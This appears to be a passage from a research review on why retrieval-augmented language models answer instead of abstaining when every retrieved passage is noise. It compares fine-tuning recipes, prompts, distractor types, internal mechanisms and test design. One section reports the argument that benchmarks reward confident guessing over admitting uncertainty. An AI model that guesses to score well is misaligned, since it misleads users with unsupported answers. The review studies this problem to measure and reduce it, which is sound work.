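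Losing this reaction made the model more accurate overall. The share of questions with either a correct answer or a proper abstention rose from 0.290 in the untuned model to 0.400 in the golden-only version and 0.430 in the golden-plus-noise version. Correct answers roughly quadrupled, while wrong answers rose only from 53% to between 57% and 60%. The denoise rate rose from 19.1% to 65.8% and 69.1%, respectively. A developer whose users can tolerate wrong answers would have good reason to prefer either answer-only version to the untuned model.

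The noise-only version shows that better targets can restore the old abstention rate and also improve which questions the model abstains on. It abstained on 42.3% of questions, only slightly more than the untuned model, but it chose them better, abstaining on 27% of the questions it could answer from memory and about 58% of those it couldn't. Its overall accuracy of 0.620 was the highest of the six. But because no passage in its training held the answer, it had learned to base abstention on memory alone. When one of the ten passages was golden, it still abstained on 23.0% of questions, and its overall accuracy was 0.787, compared with 0.863 for the untuned model.

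Adding always-answer examples nearly cancelled the effect of the noise-only ones. Although the mixed version was trained on the same "I don't know" targets, it abstained on just 6.0% of questions when every passage was noise, and it gave as many wrong answers as the untuned model. R-tuning instead increased abstention to 71.7%. It gave the fewest wrong answers but abstained on 67.8% of the questions it could answer. The R-tuned model was trained without passages, and when tested without them it abstained on only 19.0% of questions, so the noise made it abstain far more often than the training alone did.

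### Fine-tuning that overrides an instruction

In a second comparison, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages (*Sufficient Context*). In one version, they trained the model to give the reference answer to every question. They ran the experiment separately on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that require several facts to answer.

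| Question set | Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Untuned | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| MuSiQue | Answer-only targets | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| HotpotQA | Untuned | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| HotpotQA | Answer-only targets | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |

The test prompt instructed the model to respond with "I don't know" if it was uncertain or did not know the answer. The training prompt contained the same instruction, but all 2,000 training examples followed it with an answer rather than an abstention. Such training would encourage the model to ignore the instruction. This may also be why worked examples did not change RAAT's behaviour, although its training prompts were different.

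The fine-tuned Mistral gained far less from always answering than Qwen did. Its correct answers rose by 2.6 points on MuSiQue and fell by 3.2 on HotpotQA, while its wrong answers rose by 9.2 and 12.4 points. One likely reason is that Mistral could recall fewer of the answers, so forcing it to answer added mostly wrong ones. Without passages, the untuned Mistral correctly answered only 6.6% of the MuSiQue questions and 32% of the HotpotQA ones, whereas Qwen could answer about half of its test questions from memory.

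Joren and colleagues also changed a fifth of the targets to "I don't know", either at random or only where the passages were insufficient. These models still abstained much less often than the untuned model, on 0.8% to 2.2% of questions. This fits the earlier calculation for examples the model can't tell apart, since 80% of the targets were still answers.

The figures do not isolate cases where every passage was noise, because the passages sometimes contained the answer. Training was also unstable, and Joren and colleagues kept the saved version that gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that answer more often.

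### Abstention in large models as released

Joren and colleagues ran their main tests on large models as released, without further fine-tuning. They define a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer matches the reference. Insufficient contexts include those that are all noise and those that contain only part of the information needed to answer.

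People labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by this definition and judged 45.2% of the contexts insufficient. When the context was insufficient, the 2024 models abstained from 50.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 73.1% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) of the time. GPT-4o answered wrongly in 15.4% of these cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 36.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 40.4%. When the context was sufficient, no model abstained more than 11.1% of the time. The models clearly abstained more often when evidence was missing, but the differences between them are uncertain because there were only about 52 insufficient cases.

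Retrieval also made the large models abstain less overall. The share of questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them. GPT-4o's fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may increase a model's confidence. Part of the decline is appropriate. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and 77.4% of the contexts retrieved for it were sufficient to answer the question. In Zhou and colleagues' test, where every passage was noise, retrieval instead raised Qwen's abstention rate from 2.7% to 36.3%.

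A model can have some basis for its answer even when the context is insufficient. Across three question sets, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that memory explains most of these correct answers, but some questions can be guessed because they allow only a yes or a no, and others can be answered by combining a fact from the passages with memory. For example, one question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages name the actresses but not their roles, which a model can supply from memory.

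### Differences among current models

Recent results vary so widely that no single figure describes how often an untuned model abstains. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Gemma-4-31B identified more than 99% of the questions that the supplied context could not answer, and GPT-5-nano identified 94%. But in the study by do Rosario and colleagues, Google's commercial RAG product declined only 4 times in 3,000 questions. On the 54 occasions when a question fell outside the documents, Google's product answered nearly every time, OpenAI's answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times. The products differ in their search systems and instructions as well as their models, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

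*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found large differences in over-abstention. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the evidence was insufficient, many of the models gave plausible but unsupported answers.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports the widest spread between models. It tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions and gave them a way to abstain. The questions don't test retrieval, but they show how much the models differ in their general readiness to decline. When the correct option was present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 0.0% of questions, its newer GPT-6 Astra on 63.0%, and Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, so the choice of model mattered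 far more than whether a correct answer was available.

Models also decline in different ways. Thakur and colleagues found that without retrieval, 32.4% of responses to their unanswerable Minecraft questions denied the question's premise, for instance by stating that the item did not exist. With one round of retrieval, this fell to 13.8%, and most model families mainly gave some form of "I don't know". Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for the same behaviour if one counts only "I don't know" and the other counts any form of declining, including premise denials.

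### How much an instruction can change

An explicit instruction can take a model from always answering to never answering. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct three true but off-topic passages and instructed it to answer only from the context, or say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. The model abstained in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to answer from its own knowledge, it never abstained and was right 83.7% of the time.

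The model was following the strict rule it had been given. Under the permissive rule, it should have answered most of the questions it abstained on, because it knew the answers. The test therefore does not show that the model could recognise a question that neither the passages nor its own knowledge could answer. The 147 runs also covered only 37 distinct questions, and off-topic passages are easier to dismiss than the related but unhelpful ones a search usually returns.

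*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) isolates the effect of the instruction better, though on older models and without retrieval. Three OpenAI models were given 100 questions with no supporting evidence, and only abstention counted as correct. None of the models abstained on any question unless instructed to. When instructed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. Testing a model with a prompt that does not mention abstention may therefore show little about whether it can abstain. But since no question called for an answer, a model that had stopped answering altogether would also have scored 100%.

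Tests that include answerable questions can reveal the drawback of telling models to abstain. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, a strict prompt led models to decline many questions they could have answered. How well such instructions work also depends on the kind of noise. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Setiawan, 2026) found that telling small untuned models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A passage about the wrong actor or year may contain something that looks like an answer, so the instruction to abstain never seems to apply.

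### The explanation from general training

If models answer too readily before any retrieval fine-tuning, part of the cause must be their earlier training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who want high scores will keep whatever training makes their models guess.

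Training on human preferences may add to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices then scores a plausible made-up answer higher than an admission of ignorance, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well.

Two findings from outside retrieval fit this account. *AbstentionBench* compared reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the instruction-following model they were built on. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on every dataset. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information, although they did well on solvable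 ones. Further reinforcement learning helped, but models still detected missing information more often than they abstained because of it, so they sometimes noticed the problem and answered anyway.

The explanation accounts well for high rates of answering in untuned models. It can't account for the drop to zero in Zhou and colleagues' test or in Joren and colleagues', because the before and after versions in each test had the same general training. It also does little to explain why models from the same company differ as much as GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra.

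The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe also applies to retrieval fine-tuning. In Zhou and colleagues' all-noise test, the golden-plus-noise version answered 43.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for the noise-only version, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. A benchmark that counts only correct answers doesn't penalize wrong ones, so a developer who uses it to choose between the two training recipes will choose golden-plus-noise, which produces a model that never abstains.

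### What each cause accounts for

Training targets are the best-supported cause of the final drop in abstention to zero. In both controlled comparisons, answer-only targets eliminated the starting model's abstention, a drop of about 36 percentage points in one and 9 to 12 in the other. On "neither" questions, Qwen's abstention rate fell from about 37% to zero. The mixed version adds to this evidence, since always-answer examples nearly eliminated abstention even alongside examples that taught it.

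However, most of the wrong answers did not depend on fine-tuning. The untuned Qwen and Mistral models already gave 78% to 93% as many wrong answers as their answer-only versions. The Llama models that Sun and colleagues tested did not abstain even before fine-tuning, so none of their measured failure to abstain can be attributed to RAAT or Ret-Robust.

Fasolino's 147 runs and the tests on OpenAI's models show that instructions have a large effect on some post-trained models. But an instruction included in every prompt had no effect on the answer-only Mistral. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the model's earlier training, so neither cause accounts for a fixed share of the behaviour. Answer-only fine-tuning does the most damage to a model that used to abstain when told to, because the model stops abstaining and instructions, the simplest way to restore the habit, no longer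 work.

Both controlled comparisons used models of about 7 billion parameters, and neither tested the untuned and fine-tuned versions with and without an instruction to abstain. It is unknown how quickly training on answer-only targets would reduce the tendency to decline in a model that declines as readily as GPT-6 Astra. A developer can measure the change in a particular system by testing the model before and after fine-tuning with the same all-noise questions and the same prompt.

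## Where the wrong answers come from when no passage helps

When every passage is noise, a model that still answers may copy a plausible item from a distractor, guess from memory, or make up a statement and attribute it to a passage. Developers need to know which of these their model does, because a filter that removes distractors can prevent copying but not guessing.

### One question, three wrong answers

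Suppose someone asks where the Oberoi Group has its head office, and the search returns only the passage about the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta. The correct answer is Delhi. A model that doesn't know this could go wrong in three ways:

- "Jakarta" copies the only city in the passage.
- "Mumbai" is a guess from memory, plausible for an Indian company but absent from the passage.
- "The document states that 'the Oberoi Group has its head office in Mumbai'" invents a source. The city is still a guess, but the false quotation gives the user a reason to trust it.

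A model can also invent a source for a correct answer, as RAFT's noise-only examples train it to do.

A model can copy a wrong answer even when the right one is in the input. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, asked Llama-3.2-3B when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. One passage gave the correct date, April 2005. Another gave September 29, 2007, as the date when episodes dubbed by a different company aired there, and the model answered with that date. Without the first passage, the wrong date would have been the only candidate in the input.

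A guess from memory is easiest to recognise when the model has no passages. When Llama 3.3 70B answered without retrieval that copper horse armor gives 8 armor points in Minecraft, the number could only have come from its weights.

### How an observer can tell them apart

The quickest check is to search the passages for the answer and for any words the model quotes. If a quotation appears in none of them, the model invented it. A paraphrase may not share any wording with its source, so the observer has to compare meanings. Amiraz and colleagues used a second model to judge whether a passage implies the statement "the answer to [question] is [answer]". They did this to exclude passages that support the correct answer, but an observer could use the same statement with the model's wrong answer to check whether any passage supports it.

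A model that answers "Jakarta" when a passage contains the word may not have copied it, since it might have guessed Jakarta anyway. Researchers can test this by running the question again without passages, or by changing every "Jakarta" in the passage to "Bangkok".

| Check | Copied "Jakarta" | Guessed "Mumbai" | Quotation invented around "Mumbai" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the passages | City found | City not found | Quotation not found |
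| Run again without passages | City usually changes | City usually stays | City usually stays |
| Change Jakarta to Bangkok | Answer becomes Bangkok | Answer stays Mumbai | City stays Mumbai |

Models often choose words partly at random, so the observer should repeat each run several times or set the model to pick the most probable token at every step.

With several passages in the input, the observer can remove them one at a time. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the influence of a passage cᵢ within a set C as:

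φᵢ = v(C) − v(C without cᵢ)

Here v scores the model's output against the correct answer, so a passage has negative influence if removing it improves the output. To trace a wrong answer, an observer can remove each passage in turn and check whether the answer changes. This takes one extra run per passage, and most removals will have little effect, since about 80% of the passages in Deng and colleagues' data had an influence near zero. The method can also miss copying when two passages mention Jakarta, because removing either one leaves the other. Deng and colleagues remove near-duplicates first for this reason, and an observer could also remove every passage containing the suspect answer at once.

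Some answers fit none of the three descriptions neatly. For example, the model might answer "Mumbai" when it has no passage, but "Singapore" when given a passage that doesn't mention Singapore. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found cases in which irrelevant text made the model recall unrelated knowledge, which displaced the right answer.

### What the denoise rate measures

Sun and colleagues describe answering from noise as over-reliance on retrieved information. Their own measurements can be used to test that description. A model that relies too heavily on its passages should have a low denoise rate, which is the share of memory-only questions it answers correctly. The context utilization rate is the same share for passages-only questions. The table gives both rates for each starting model and its fine-tuned counterpart.

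| Models | Denoise rate before | Denoise rate after | Context utilization before | Context utilization after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → RAAT | 85.8% | 76.3% | 49.9% | 61.7% |
| Llama-2-13B → Ret-Robust | 82.1% | 90.0% | 40.7% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3-8B → ChatQA | 76.0% | 54.5% | 42.0% | 46.8% |

All three fine-tuned models made better use of golden passages. RAAT and ChatQA also lost some of their resistance to noise, as we would expect if they relied too much on the passages. Ret-Robust became more resistant to noise but still answered every question, so over-reliance can't explain why it never abstained.

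The mixture of training examples helps explain the difference. Two-thirds of Ret-Robust's training passages were low-ranked or random, so the model could rarely lower its loss by copying from them. Sun and colleagues changed the mixture directly by retraining RAAT on examples of all four knowledge cases. Leaving out the memory-only examples lowered the denoise rate from 68.9% to 47.9%. Leaving out the passages-only examples raised it to 72.1% but lowered context utilization from 52.8% to 45.6%, because the model now relied on its memory even when a passage held the answer. Fine-tuning can therefore train a model to ignore its passages as well as to rely on them. The version trained without "neither" examples never abstained and had a denoise rate of 84.5%.

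Abstention is another possible cause of a low denoise rate, because declining a memory-only question counts the same as answering it wrongly. RAAT never abstained, so its fall is entirely due to wrong answers. Judging by Sun and colleagues' figures, ChatQA abstained needlessly on about 35 of 3,000 test questions. Roughly 340 of the 3,000 were memory-only, so even if all 35 abstentions were on those questions, they would account for only about 10 points of ChatQA's 21.5-point fall.

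Fine-tuning may also cause wrong answers by making the model forget facts. A question counts as memory-only if the untuned model answers it correctly in all ten samples without passages. If fine-tuning erased some of the facts needed for these questions, the denoise rate would fall even if the passages had no influence. Running the fine-tuned model without passages would show how much it had forgotten. Forgetting can't explain the untuned models' errors. Untuned Llama-2-7B got 14.2% of its memory-only questions wrong when given noise.

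### Which noise misleads most

Early work distinguished random text from passages that resemble the question but lack the answer. According to Amiraz and colleagues, Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) found that these related passages made answers worse, while random ones did not. However, Yoran and colleagues' tests showed that random text can also do harm.

Amiraz and colleagues replaced the two categories with a continuous score. They give a model one useless passage p with a question q, and instruct it to use only the passage and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is:

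DE = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE" given q and p

A passage's score is one minus the probability the model assigns to "NO-RESPONSE", so a probability of 0.03 gives a score of 0.97. The score measures how likely the model is to answer when given the passage, but not whether it copies the answer from the passage. The model might also ignore the instruction and answer from memory, so the score is used mainly to compare passages for the same question.

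They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the passages came from a search of Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others, in four styles:

- a passage on a related topic, such as the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own birth
- a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different
- a wrong answer that the passage denies
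- a wrong answer that the passage presents as uncertain

Of the four kinds of passage, those that gave a wrong answer with uncertainty were on average the most distracting, and those on related topics the least. A disclaimer in the passage was often not enough to stop the model from using the wrong answer. Asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* after reading that many people wrongly believe this, even though another passage gave the correct film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. This misleading passage was much less distracting for larger Llama models, scoring 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. But the ranking of passages from most to least distracting was largely the same across models.

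Real search results were even more distracting. The highest-ranked useless passage from a search with reranking was the most distracting option more often than any other kind, though for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one. Useless passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made those in the top five more distracting. So although a better search fails to find a helpful passage less often, the passages it returns when it fails are more convincing.

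Amiraz and colleagues measured the harm by placing a distractor beside the golden passage. Distractors scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. Those scoring above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, with even the 70-billion-parameter model losing 5.9.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, come closer to the all-noise case because they gave models only a single useless passage. They first sorted questions by whether the model could answer them without documents. The table shows the percentage of replies with each outcome for Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA. Some of their on-topic passages contradict the correct answer.

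| Version | Passage | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: abstained | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | On-topic | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 72.4 | 12.8 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 65.4 | 19.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | On-topic | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

The "Known: correct" column is in effect a denoise rate. The instruction-tuned version scores only 1.7% with random text, almost entirely because it abstains, so the low score doesn't show extreme reliance on the passage. On-topic noise did mislead it into giving wrong answers to 29.7% of the questions it could answer on its own.

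The base version seems to have been guessing when it gave wrong answers to unknown questions, because it gave nearly as many with random text as with on-topic text, and random text seldom contains a plausible answer to copy. These results come from 200 questions, and models differ. Under the same conditions, Llama4-17B still correctly answered 38.8% of known questions with random text, and Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 33.9%.

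Passages that state a false answer can supply a large share of a model's replies. The ConFiQA question set uses passages with deliberately altered facts and counts a reply as correct when it follows the passage. On its single-lookup questions, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the altered answer 49.0% of the time and Qwen3-8B 64.2%. Without passages, they gave it only 1.3% and 1.4% of the time, so almost all of these answers came from the passages. These figures can't be ranked exactly against the Gemma results because the models and questions differ, but they fit the pattern in the other tests that noise misleads most when it contains something specific that looks like an answer.

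Training on the most misleading passages makes a model more accurate when every passage is noise. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, half of them paired with five highly distracting passages and no golden one. On TriviaQA questions with no golden passage, the share of correct answers rose from 39.8% to 68.9%, compared with 58.4% for a version trained on ordinary reranked search results. But the target was always the correct answer, so this training biases the model against abstaining, just as RAFT does. The scores don't show whether the model answered wrongly or abstained on the remaining 31.1%.

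### Why a useless word becomes more probable

Studies of the models' internal computations suggest why copying is so common. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a wide range of language models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the input, even a random one unrelated to the question. The paper calls this effect contextual entrainment.

Such a boost can change an answer that the model has learned only weakly and leave a well-learned one unchanged, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4. Suppose that without passages, a model that has learned the answer weakly gives "Mumbai" a probability of 0.30 and "Jakarta" 0.05. If a passage that mentions Jakarta adds 2 to the score of "Jakarta", the probability of "Jakarta" rises to 0.28 and that of "Mumbai" falls to 0.23, so the model now answers "Jakarta".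 But if the model has learned the answer well and gives "Delhi" 0.80 and "Jakarta" 0.01, the same boost raises "Jakarta" only to 0.07 and leaves "Delhi" at 0.75, so the model still answers "Delhi".

*Llama See, Llama Do* traces this copying to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Setting the output of these heads to zero greatly reduced the copying and moved the models' answers back towards those they gave without the distracting text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the intervention changed the answers. But for a question in the neither case, the answer without distracting text is itself a guess, so removing the copying may only replace one wrong answer with another, such as "Jakarta" with "Mumbai".

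Later work examines how general these heads are. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test from single tokens to whole sentences and finds that earlier text affects the opinions a model expresses as well as its factual answers. It also searches for the smallest set of heads whose removal stops the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies which heads matter across many kinds of fact and which matter for only one. Switching heads off would be hard to use in a general question-answering system if each kind of question required a different set.

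### Why on-topic noise is hard to recognise

At each layer, a model represents its input as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Yeh and Li compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt with and without passages in Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Random passages shifted these states a long way, and the models were much more likely to abstain when the shift was large. On-topic noise usually shifted the states less.

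In Llama4-17B, the states for random passages had separated from the rest by layer 23. Those for golden passages and on-topic noise stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. The model apparently detects off-topic text fairly early but doesn't reliably detect whether on-topic text contains the answer. This matches the Gemma test, where the instruction-tuned version almost always abstained after random text but often answered wrongly after on-topic noise.

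The base models rarely abstained, and random text caused almost no such shift in them. Yeh and Li conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the response to useless text. They did not test whether altering the hidden states would change the answers, so the shift may accompany abstention without causing it.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* examined a different signal, whether a passage agrees with what the model remembers. In hidden states from Qwen models of four sizes, agreeing and conflicting statements formed separate groups, and the separation was generally clearer in deeper layers. A small classifier, or probe, could tell the two apart, but adding irrelevant text made the difference less clear. Such a probe could help a system decide whether to answer, but there may be no conflict to detect when neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the answer.

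### Interventions on neurons, attention and decoding

In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) also tried to change how models use passages, by editing individual neurons. They looked for neurons whose response to the passages most raised the probability of the correct answer and whose contribution varied most between questions. They chose five of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiplied their weights by seven. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 55.1% to 58.9%, while strengthening randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The same method raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by only about one point.

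Questions in three question sets were separated by whether any retrieved document contained the answer. The table compares the edited Llama model with the plain one and with PA-RAG, a version fine-tuned to give complete, robust and well-cited answers.

| Version | NQ, answer present | SciQ, answer present | HotpotQA, answer present | NQ, answer absent | SciQ, answer absent | HotpotQA, answer absent |
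|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.0% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Edited neurons | 82.0% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| PA-RAG | 85.3% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 13.4% |

PA-RAG did best when the passages contained the answer and worst when they didn't, so it got better at reading but lost some of its ability to answer from memory. The edited model avoided most of that loss. But these scores count only correct answers, so they don't measure how often either version gave unsupported answers.

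In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to find separate neurons for relevant and irrelevant passages. Their first search found 7,380 neurons associated with relevant passages and 7,036 with irrelevant ones, but 6,240 were in both groups. A model therefore seems to handle both kinds of passage with many of the same neurons, which makes it difficult to switch off the response to one kind without affecting the other.

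The method discarded the neurons shared between groups and kept 100 that responded mainly to irrelevant text. The first training stage adjusted these neurons so that the model would end its output immediately when the passages were useless. The second stage trained the model to extract relevant evidence from mixed passages, adjusting three whole layers as well as the selected neurons. Average accuracy across seven question sets rose from 60.1% to 66.3%. Because the second stage changed so much more of the model, the gain can't be credited to the 100 neurons alone. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often the final model still answers when it should abstain.

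Other interventions make the model rely more on its passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* removes irrelevant statements, marks those that conflict with the model's memory, and trains the model to pay more attention to the marked text. On the single-lookup ConFiQA questions, this raised the share of altered answers from 49.0% to 91.7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 64.2% to 94.3% for Qwen3-8B. The training helps when passages contain newer or private facts that should override the model's memory, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat an error when a passage is wrong.

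Another approach needs no further training. It changes decoding, the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Context-aware decoding (CAD) favours tokens that the passages make more probable. On the same ConFiQA questions, CAD lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 49.0% to 38.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 64.2% to 62.0%, while a related method, COIECD, raised them to 60.1% and 73.6%. In Kim and Park's tests on ordinary questions, CAD slightly lowered the average accuracy of both models. CAD is also a poor fit for an all-noise context, because giving more weight to a passage about Jakarta makes "Jakarta" a more likely answer.

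## How to test a model with useless passages

Many evaluations of these interventions count only correct answers, so an abstention and an invented answer both score zero. To tell the two apart, a tester has to establish, for each question, the information stored in the model and the contents of its passages, then count abstentions separately.

### The steps in order

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in the model's training.
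2. Sort them into the four knowledge cases. Ask the model each question without passages to see what it remembers, and check whether the fetched passages contain the answer.
3. Build several all-noise contexts for each question, using different kinds of distractors, and one context with a golden passage for comparison.
4. Write an instruction that tells the model whether it may answer from memory and how to abstain. Keep it the same throughout.
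5. Run the model on every question in every context. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, run the earlier version as well.
6. Judge each reply as correct, wrong or abstaining.
7. Score each knowledge case separately.

If the questions are the same in every context, any change in the replies must come from the passages. But replacing golden passages with distractors also changes where the answers can be found. A question whose answer was only in the passages now has its answer in neither the passages nor the model's memory, and a question whose answer was in both now has it only in memory.

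This is useful because ordinary search results supply few memory-only questions. Sun and colleagues sorted 3,610 questions from Natural Questions for Llama-2-7B, and only 40 were memory-only. Another 204 had the answer in both the model's memory and the passages, so giving every question an all-noise context would raise the number of memory-only questions to 244. If the model answered 80% correctly, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points with 40 questions and 5 with 244.

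"Neither" questions are much easier to find. They made up 34% of the questions (1,241 of 3,610), and for the same model they made up 32% in TriviaQA and 43% in WebQuestions. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the shares were 33%, 24% and 41%, in the same order.

### Finding out what the model remembers

Sun and colleagues count a question as known only if the model, given no passages, answers it correctly in all ten samples (a threshold of 1.0), so a question it gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown.

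If a model has a fixed chance p of answering a question correctly, it passes this test with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of a correct answer each time | Chance that the question counts as known |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 11% |

The strict threshold makes the memory-only case reliable. If the model gets a memory-only question wrong when given noise, the noise is a likely cause. But the threshold also puts many questions about half-remembered facts into the neither case, where a correct answer from memory counts as a failure to abstain.

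Zhou and colleagues use a looser rule. They sample 16 answers to each question, also take the model's most probable answer, and sort the questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown". The model should answer questions in the first two groups and abstain on the rest. They acknowledge that the model sometimes correctly answers a question it should abstain on, partly because of where they set the threshold and partly because its answers change with the wording of the prompt.

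No single threshold suits every purpose. To avoid relying on one, a tester can put questions the model answered correctly one to nine times out of ten in a separate group and report scores with and without it. If including that group changes the score a lot, the result depends more on the threshold than on the model.

Repeated sampling also makes a consistent guess look like a learned answer. A model that tends to answer "yes" can pass ten times out of ten on a yes-or-no question even if it never learned the answer. Questions with many possible answers, such as names and dates, reduce this problem.

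### Checking what the passages contain

The easiest check is to search the passages for the text of the correct answer. This can be wrong because a passage may mention Delhi without saying that the Oberoi Group has its head office there, or it may give the right answer in different words.

Sun and colleagues instead ask GPT-4o whether the passages contain or directly imply the answer. To check this method, three people labelled 100 examples, each with a question, passages and an answer. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 93% of them, compared with 76% for string matching. With only 100 examples, GPT-4o's true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

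Some disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judgement concern how explicitly a passage has to state the answer. One question asked what kind of money to take to the Bahamas, and the passage said that the government introduced Bahamian dollar notes in 1966. GPT-4o judged that this implied the answer, while the human judgement was that the passage never states that the Bahamian dollar is the country's currency.

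Labelling errors limit the score that even an ideal model can reach. If 7% of the questions labelled "neither" actually come with a usable passage, an ideal model will answer those and abstain on the rest, so its measured abstention rate on "neither" questions will be 93%.

### Building several kinds of noise

Random passages make the test too easy for many instruction-tuned models. On-topic passages are harder, and passages that state a false answer can be harder still. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the last two kinds of passage on the same questions.

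For the contexts with missing evidence, Setiawan excluded the golden passages and any others that contained an accepted form of the answer, then took the five highest-ranked search results that remained. For the misleading contexts, software replaced the correct answer in a golden passage with something of the same type, so that a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. Each misleading context combined the altered passage with four ordinary distractors.

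Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were instructed to use only the context and to abstain if it was insufficient. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When a passage was altered, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and question set. A tester who tried only missing evidence would conclude that these models almost always abstain when they should.

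The altered passages also need checking. The software could make a clean replacement for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. With golden passages, accuracy on these questions was 22.6 and 10.7 points higher than on the rest, so Setiawan compared the two kinds of noise only on questions that had both. In a sample of 200 replacements, 26 inserted something of the wrong category, which may have made those passages easier to reject.

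Another kind of noise leaves part of the evidence in place. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates three ways to build it with the question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year as 1969.

- Deletion removes the passage with the birth year.
- Substitution replaces it with a passage about an award that the film won in 2019.
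- A question swap keeps both passages but asks where the director was born.

In one test, 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (the very small SmolLM2-135M) of 300 questions with insufficient evidence. They also declined up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient evidence.

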